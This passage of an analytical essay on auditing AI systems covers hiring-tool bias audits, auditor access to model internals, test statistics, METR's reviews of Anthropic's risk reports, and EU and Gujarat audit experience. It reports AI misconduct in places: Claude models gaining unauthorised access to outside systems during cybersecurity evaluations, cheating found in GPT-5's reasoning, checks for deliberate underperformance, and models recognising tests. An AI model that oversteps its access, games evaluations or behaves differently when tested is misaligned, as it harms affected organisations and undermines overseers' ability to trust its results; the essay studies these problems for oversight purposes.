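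Some applicants may also be rejected by every employer they try. Of the applicants in the Pymetrics data who applied for ten positions, the software did not recommend 4% for any of them, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if employers had judged independently. This could happen even if every employer's impact ratios were perfect, because the rejected people need not share a race or sex. An auditor could find the problem only by following individual applicants from one employer to another, which the city does not require.

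### Precise criteria and broad ones

Many of the faults in New York's audits come from the figures the city chose. It could instead ask for a ratio for each job with enough applicants, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, along with the ratio's 95% interval and the range of values it could take given the missing data. An auditor could calculate all of these from records employers already hold. These criteria would be as easy to check as the present ones and would obscure much less.

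The same approach will not work for validity, recruiters' later decisions or an agent's extra questions, at least until there is an agreed measure for each. An alternative is a broad criterion, such as a rule that a hiring tool must not disadvantage anyone unfairly. That would cover applicants with disabilities, useless tests and unequal demands for evidence. But it would bring back the problem of defining "fair", and an employer could look for an auditor with a lenient definition. The EU's Digital Services Act takes the broad approach by requiring large platforms to assess "systemic risks".

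Even New York's precise rule leaves much to the auditor. While the city was revising its draft, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that make an audit adequate. The random test scores later justified this warning by showing that an auditor could follow the formula exactly and learn nothing about the tool.

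In principle, a law can combine the two approaches by requiring certain figures as a minimum and also requiring auditors to look for other harm. New York's rules already require auditors to calculate the ratios "at a minimum", so auditors are free to study age or disability as well. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups on the city's list. Legislators who want auditors to look for a harm will probably have to name it in the law, even if they cannot yet say how to measure it.

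## Whether an auditor can see enough to reach a conclusion

An auditor in New York needs little more than a table of applicants and results, although missing demographic data can leave even that table inconclusive. An auditor has to see much more to find out why a tool ranks women lower, or whether a developer would notice its model breaking into someone's computers. This extra access costs money and exposes secrets. Cen and Alur describe deciding how much access to give as a balance between a company's proprietary information, security and privacy, and the auditor's limited budget and skills.

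### What each kind of access supports

An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs of her choice and record the outputs, as anyone can with ChatGPT. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, partly because the evidence clearly comes from the system itself. If a hiring tool ranks an application lower after the auditor changes only the name, she has shown that the tool treats the two names differently, whatever its developers intended. She can repeat the test on a competing tool that works differently, run it before launch, and try situations that have not yet arisen. But she can't learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a court may want to know both.

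Slightly more access can save a lot of testing. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. An auditor who can see these probabilities can work out how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if it never appears in her tests.

Model internals are the learned weights and the calculations the model makes with them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for giving auditors access to these internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, when auditors of leading models mostly saw only outputs. An auditor with the weights can use software to search for the inputs most likely to defeat a safeguard, which is more effective than guessing. She can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to learn whether it lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. She can also study the calculations to find what caused a result, although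 they are much harder to interpret than an answer in plain English.

Cen and Alur agree that outputs are not always enough, but they think auditors often don't need access to everything, because nobody can design a separate audit for every system on the market. That makes sense for hiring tools, which many companies sell. It is less persuasive for the most capable models, because only a few companies build them and a mistake could be serious enough to justify designing an audit for one model.

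Knowing how a model was trained, and on what data, helps an auditor explain a result and decide whether to trust it. If the training data included her test questions, a high score may show only that the model had memorised the answers. If the developer trained a chatbot to earn high ratings from users, she has a reason to test it for flattery, but she can't conclude that it flatters users until she has run the test.

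When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used two kinds of information besides the model's answers. The first was the reasoning GPT-5 wrote while it worked. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed this reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. The second was OpenAI's written answers to a checklist, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. These answers are weaker evidence than the reasoning because METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

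Internal records and staff interviews are the main evidence about the company itself. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor of a frontier developer should see, among other things, its governance records and how it allocates computing power. If the records show that managers overruled a warning, she can ask them why in interviews. Staff can misremember or protect their employer, so she should compare their accounts with the records.

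Records can also be incomplete by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. An auditor who accepted the July search as complete would have undercounted the incidents, and an outsider testing Claude through its public website could not have found the error.

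Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that it could detect incidents like those four, but weaker evidence that it would catch a kind nobody had thought to look for. An auditor given the same files would also have had to rely on software, because no team could read that many.

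### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests of a chatbot and sees no dangerous answer. The chatbot may still give dangerous answers, because a rare failure can easily escape 10,000 tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* by setting the probability of *n* tests without a failure equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, which gives approximately 3/*n*. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

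| Clean tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

Whether 300 possible failures are too many depends on what happens when the system fails. A recruiter can put up with 300 badly formatted summaries, but if each failure could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the auditor needs different evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary skill even after fine-tuning. A model without the skill can't provide that help however often it is used, so the auditor doesn't need to count failures, but the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the auditor tried to draw out the skill.

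The verdict also depends on what the auditor initially presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure in which a presumption stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare this to the burden of proof in law. Suppose a rule allows one dangerous answer in 10,000, and a chatbot has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. If the auditor presumes that the chatbot complies, it passes because she has no evidence against it. If she presumes that it does not, it fails because the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it complies.

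Both auditors calculated correctly. The criteria should state the choice between their approaches so that readers can see it. There is a good case for putting the burden on the company when a failure could kill people, but doing so for minor faults would make audits expensive and achieve little.

### When tests do not resemble use

The calculation above assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor drew them from the mix of situations in which the system will be used. Audits often break both assumptions. For example, an auditor may reach 10,000 tests by writing 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios. If the chatbot handles all versions of a scenario in the same way, she has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

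An auditor may also leave a situation out of her tests. Suppose 1% of real conversations last for hours, but all her tests are short. The chatbot could pass every test and still fail in every long conversation, or 10,000 times in a million conversations. Running more short tests would not reveal this. She needs records of how people use the system, so access to internal data can matter even for an audit of outputs. Before launch there are no such records, and she has to guess how people will use it.

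Criminals make the problem worse because they look for ways around a system's safeguards. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep rewording the request until something works, then share the wording with others. A request that would turn up once in a million ordinary conversations may then turn up thousands of times. For this kind of risk, an auditor learns more from a few skilled people trying to break the safeguards than from a large random sample, but she can't use their results to calculate a failure rate.

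A system may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### How long a conclusion lasts

An audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they expire. The obvious cause is a model update, after which the auditor's 10,000 clean tests apply only to a version that nobody uses any more.

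New tools can matter just as much, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that can only write text may give bad advice about a computer system, but one that can also run commands may damage the system. In the Claude incidents, the evaluations were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and Claude's instructions described them that way. A configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet, so actions meant for a simulated target reached real ones. An auditor who had judged those evaluations safe on the assumption that they were isolated would have been wrong.

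New users can undermine an audit's conclusion even if the product hasn't changed. An auditor might test a homework assistant with adults and find its answers about medicines suitably cautious, and schools might then give it to ten-year-olds. Or a hospital might buy a hiring tool that was audited on applications for shop jobs. The company selling the product may not see either case as a change, so it is unlikely to call the auditor back.

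METR deals with part of this problem by stating the period its findings cover. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that for risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), assessing a whole company at intervals was much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This seems right, since a developer may use a model internally for months before the public sees it. But an assessment takes time to write, and the models can change before anyone reads it.

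### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covers its models as they stood on 15 July 2026, and shows how these difficulties combine. In one section, the company claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its argument has several parts:

- The models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody had noticed, was very unlikely.
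- If a model had known faults, or hidden ones that appeared only in certain situations, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

One of the two main models in the report, known only as Model 2, was in use inside the company but not on sale, so outsiders could not test it themselves.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent and whether the report's evidence supported it, but they could not inspect the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

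Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples withheld from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

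METR agreed with Anthropic but found its evidence inadequate, and a newspaper could truthfully report either finding alone. A financial auditor who believed a company's profit figure but found its records too poor to support it would not sign an unqualified opinion. AI auditors have no such convention, so readers need to know both of METR's findings.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict after reviewing another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report established this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse, and had counted one missing response as a "no". If METR had used only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by other evidence, including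 its own tests of the model.

The reason Jurkovic and colleagues gave in October, the model's limited abilities, may also soon stop applying. Those limits protect people only until a more capable model replaces it, and the review appeared 14 weeks after the date it covered. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Better safeguards might keep the risk low as the models improve, but METR had less confidence in that part of Anthropic's case.

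### What fuller access added

METR made that estimate with much better access. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

They also compared the public and private versions of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one difference. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement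 was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate look like a clear result.

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's warning threshold. A reader with only the public report could hardly have reached that conclusion.

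### The companies' reasons for limiting access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two common reasons for not publishing everything, commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse. Both are weaker reasons for withholding material from an auditor who has agreed to protect it.

Security is a stronger reason to limit what auditors take away, because attackers can target them too. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and used up a large amount of credit. Other attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses. If METR had held a copy of a company's weights, a successful attack could have been far more damaging.

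Privacy matters most when the evidence consists of real conversations or job applications. Customers who told a chatbot about an illness did not expect an auditor to read about it. Cen and Alur note that European regulators may use personal data only to the extent that is necessary and proportionate for their task. Auditors could follow the same rule, for example by asking for totals first and reading individual records only when something in the totals needs explaining.

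Several remedies for these concerns are already in use, though others exist only on paper.

| Remedy | Concern it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors work in the company's offices on its equipment. | Theft and copying of secrets | In use at Anthropic. Illinois will let developers insist on reading confidential material on site when its audits begin in 2028. |
| Auditors test a model through an interface that hides its workings. | Theft of the model | In use, for example in US government tests of face recognition |
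| The company may redact the published report, and the auditor may say whether this affected the findings. | Disclosure of secrets to the public | In use between Anthropic and METR |
| Only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. | Leaks from the audit firm | Used in other industries. Brundage and colleagues propose it for frontier AI. |
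| An AI system summarises or analyses material that no outsider may read. | Secrets too sensitive for any auditor | Proposed |
| Auditors obtain records that the company could not have forged, as the highest AI Assurance Level would require. | Deception by the company | Proposed, but not yet feasible |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have space in the company's offices. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report, writes that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what the METR employees publish. It can still demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material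 and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are a clear improvement on those of the October review, when Anthropic could have stopped publication, but they give the public little more to check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's progress. METR can say that evidence is missing and how much it matters, but readers have to trust METR's description of it.

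Access also does not guarantee a good audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. A second team could repeat an analysis of redacted data only with the same access as the first. Anthropic says it is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. If Anthropic let one of them examine the evidence behind METR's estimate, the public would have a second independent assessment of material it cannot see.

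## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the company can be independent

An auditor who has seen enough to reach a conclusion must still be willing to publish it. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to overlook faults, or to agree to an audit scope that excludes them.

Defenders of commissioned audits reply that auditors put themselves at risk by flattering a client. Companies hire auditors that outsiders trust, so a firm that misleads those outsiders may lose its other clients. People who relied on a false report may sue. Professional rules forbid certain conflicts of interest, and overseers such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can fine audit firms or stop them from working.

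Whether these restraints are strong enough depends partly on money. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $200,000 in profit from a client over the next few years, and would lose it by publishing a bad report. A false report would cost her firm $1 million if anyone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, and she comes out ahead by misleading her readers. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $300,000 and honesty pays. In general, money favours an honest report when

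*p* × *L* > *F*

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* the loss that would follow and *F* the future profit at stake. Few auditors would do this sum. Many would report honestly at a loss, and others may lean towards a client without noticing. But a reform can change any of the three quantities, and the evidence from Europe and India suggests which ones matter.

### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

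Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to commission and pay for an annual audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise and no conflicts of interest, and that the Act restricts long relationships between an auditor and a platform. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with all its main duties under the Act, from answering users' complaints to assessing systemic risks, and with any voluntary codes it has joined.

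For each duty, the auditor can give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or she can decline to reach a conclusion. If an opinion is not positive, she must recommend specific measures. The platform publishes her report along with its account of what it will do in response.

The first reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, conducted 17 of these audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The results were harsher than one might expect from auditors the platforms had chosen. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, reports adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share with a negative overall opinion at 84%, or 16 services.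 The higher count may include two services that received no overall opinion.

The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The table gives KPMG's figures for both rounds.

| | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
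|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

A few failed duties are apparently enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG, which audits TikTok and so has an interest in how the system looks, describes the trend as steady improvement. But the shares for individual duties leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion and still add up to 100%. If an auditor gives a negative opinion on a duty one year and declines to conclude the next, the figures improve even if the platform has changed nothing.

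These results still count against the simplest version of the complaint, that a paid auditor will say whatever the client wants. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second, even though, by Albert's count, it had not changed auditors.

The auditors were much stricter about some duties than others. In the second round, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Only 5% were negative on the far broader duty to identify and assess systemic risks, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% reached no conclusion. An auditor can easily check whether a message went out on time, but to say that a platform has misjudged its effect on elections, she has to defend her own judgement against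 a client who may disagree.

### Benchmarks that the platforms wrote

Many duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) contain words such as "timely" and "frequently", which somebody must define before an auditor can check compliance. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that the platforms often wrote these definitions themselves. When EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the Act as its audit criteria and added "management's definition" where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

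Meta interpreted a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook began suspending people at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepts that threshold can confirm that Facebook applies it, but someone who has reported six illegal posts by the same person might not agree that Facebook complies with the Act.

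The EU's detailed rules for these audits are partly to blame, because they tell auditors to draw on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that auditors must still interpret the Act, because they have to assess compliance with it. His reading is more sensible, since otherwise a platform could satisfy any vague duty by defining it loosely. FTI Consulting, which audited X, showed that an auditor could do more by applying published readability tests to X's terms of service, which the Act requires to be clear and intelligible.

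Auditors took a similar approach to systemic risks, mostly checking whether the platform had a documented procedure. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to make these assessments. They did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed.

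It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the fee. EY and Meta agreed in advance, in their contract, on what EY would not judge. But the law was also new, nobody had set benchmarks, and the auditors had few precedents. The reports did make the platforms' definitions public, so outsiders can now argue about whether seven infringements is too many.

### Duties that the Commission was investigating

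EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in the first round, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. In each case the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, was already investigating. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen, so EY could not be sure its own evidence was sufficient. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases.

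Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for EY's declining to judge because somebody else might know more. That reasoning would let an auditor decline to judge almost anything. EY could not blame a lack of access, because it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits. Albert suspects that the auditors were worried about liability. An auditor could face legal or professional trouble for approving a platform's conduct if the Commission later condemned it.

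This complicates the argument that liability keeps auditors honest. The threat of a lawsuit makes a true unfavourable opinion risky as well as a false favourable one, and an auditor can avoid both risks by giving no opinion. That is more honest than unearned approval, but it leaves the public without an independent view of the duties in greatest doubt, possibly for years if a platform appeals against the Commission's decision. The Commission had not formally addressed the practice when Albert wrote, after the second round of audits.

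### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting did not follow the coalition's advice. It gave an opinion on X's duties to manage systemic risks even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of those risks. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on those duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not produce that assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how far they spread. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without considering whether leaving the posts up also created risks. FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met the duty to keep supporting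 documents, a check other platforms passed easily, because it could not verify that X had kept them.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, saying that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, which followed the coalition's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG reports that the audit opinions on X's individual duties were all positive or positive with comments, presumably excluding those on which BDO gave no conclusion. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

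Albert reads this as a company getting rid of a critic. The timing supports his reading but does not prove it, since companies also change auditors over price or workload, and AliExpress changed auditors too. Some EU audit rules require periodic changes to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients. The sequence of events also does not show that BDO did poor work or that FTI read the law correctly. FTI may have found more faults than other auditors partly because X had more.

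The case shows that a platform can replace its auditor straight after a negative opinion. X could also have known from the coalition's published advice how BDO was likely to treat the disputed duties. As a result, no independent party told the public in 2025 whether X had corrected the faults FTI found. Other audit firms will have noticed that the strictest firm lost its client.

### How auditors tested the platforms' algorithms

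Even a strict auditor needs tests that could reveal a fault. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three sets of duties that concern algorithms. It covers the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, and on TikTok, by KPMG.

The first duty was to let users change how the platform recommends content. At YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed only that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG wrote that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system.

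The second duty was to avoid using profiling to target advertisements at users the platform is reasonably certain are minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure and did not explain how it had checked. At Facebook, "reasonable certainty" meant the age the user had typed in, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

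The third was a ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. This test would not detect an advertiser who targeted people with a certain illness through their viewing habits.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach less favourable conclusions, while unsupported claims accompanied positive ones. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and their public versions omit confidential annexes, which may describe better tests. If the pattern is general, it rewards auditors for leaving out their doubts. But EY's YouTube report expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", according to Holznagel, and other auditors' reports contained similar statements.

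Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use simulated users, much as outside researchers like themselves use sock puppets. An earlier study found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to some test accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this.

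The thin testing may come from the audit standard rather than a conflict of interest. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, whose methods come from finance, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. An accounting firm might test a recommendation system just as lightly if the Commission paid it. The European audits can't show whether a conflict of interest is to blame, because they include no platforms whose auditors someone else chose and paid.

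### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on factories that did have such a group. The researchers worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a certified auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

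The scheme's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

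The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

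The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Many auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

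Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the improvement came from a change in how auditors behaved, not from honest firms joining the new scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties,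 such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the new rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers colluded with the auditors.

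The regulator changed its own scheme in January 2015. The changes included random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

### From chimneys to algorithms

The lessons from Gujarat apply best to audits that produce a number. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar result, and a second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records. Checking an auditor's work this way is much harder when the question is whether Facebook has adequately considered its effect on elections, because two honest auditors might disagree.

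The faults also differ. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings, whereas critics of the European audits describe loose definitions, light tests and missing opinions. Random assignment would remove the reward for leniency, but auditors would still not know what "timely" means. If the Commission had randomly picked X's second auditor from the firms that did most of the first-round audits, it would probably still have picked one that followed the coalition's advice.

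Large accounting firms also have more reputation to lose than small firms selling cheap pollution reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may behave better in a market with a few big firms, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without a regulator watching.

The experiment does weaken the common defence that certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of striking off keep commissioned auditors honest. Gujarat had all three, and its auditors still misled the regulator on a large scale. The client chose and paid them. Hardly anyone repeated their work, so *p* in the formula was close to zero, even though *L* was high on paper.

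### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Difficulty in AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company cannot pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. | Few firms have the skills, and each new auditor must learn a complicated system. |
| Pooled fees | A common fund pays the auditor, so her report does not affect her income from the company. | Somebody has to set the fee. If it is too low, auditors will skimp. |
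| Limits on other business | The auditor cannot sell the company advice or depend on it for most of her income. | There are few frontier AI developers, so a specialised firm may live off one or two. |
| Cooling-off periods | People cannot move straight from the company to its auditor, or back. | They keep out some of those who know the systems best. |
| A body that oversees auditors | Somebody inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. | The body needs legal powers and access to confidential evidence. |

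Random assignment and pooled fees reduce *F*, the future profit that an honest auditor puts at risk. They work best together, because if a regulator assigns the auditor but the company still negotiates her fee, the company can reward a favorable report. If the fund pays too little, she cannot afford to do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to understand a client. A fixed term might also work without random assignment. If X had been required to keep its first auditor for three years, it could not have replaced FTI after one bad report.

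Limits on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client are harder to apply to frontier AI than to accounting. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels might cost $1 million or more. Under a 10% limit, a firm would need at least $10 million in yearly fees to take on one such client, and they suspect that AI may need a higher threshold. They also suggest a compromise on cooling-off periods that would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

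Brundage and colleagues also list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report, but it may care little about harms that its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence, though they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

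An overseer that repeats audits would be the most useful first step, because it could make misconduct more likely to be exposed without first changing how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues propose that a second auditor with the same access redo some audits, and that somebody measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. But inspection doesn't prevent all misconduct. Albert reports that in late 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. The regulator found the problem only after it had gone on for several years.

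None of these remedies is in the White House accord, under which six companies are due to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict rules on qualifications would favour firms like hers, but her criticism is fair. Until such rules exist, the six companies could publish each auditor's name, fee, other business with the company and length of contract, so that readers can judge the relationship.

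## Whether anything changes after an audit

A company can ignore an audit even when the auditor is independent and has seen everything. Six things have to happen for an audit to improve a system. Somebody has to carry it out and publish it, or at least give it to a person with power over the system. That person has to read it, believe it and act on it, and then somebody has to check that the change worked. If each step succeeds four times in five, only about one audit in four completes all six, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26.

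### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

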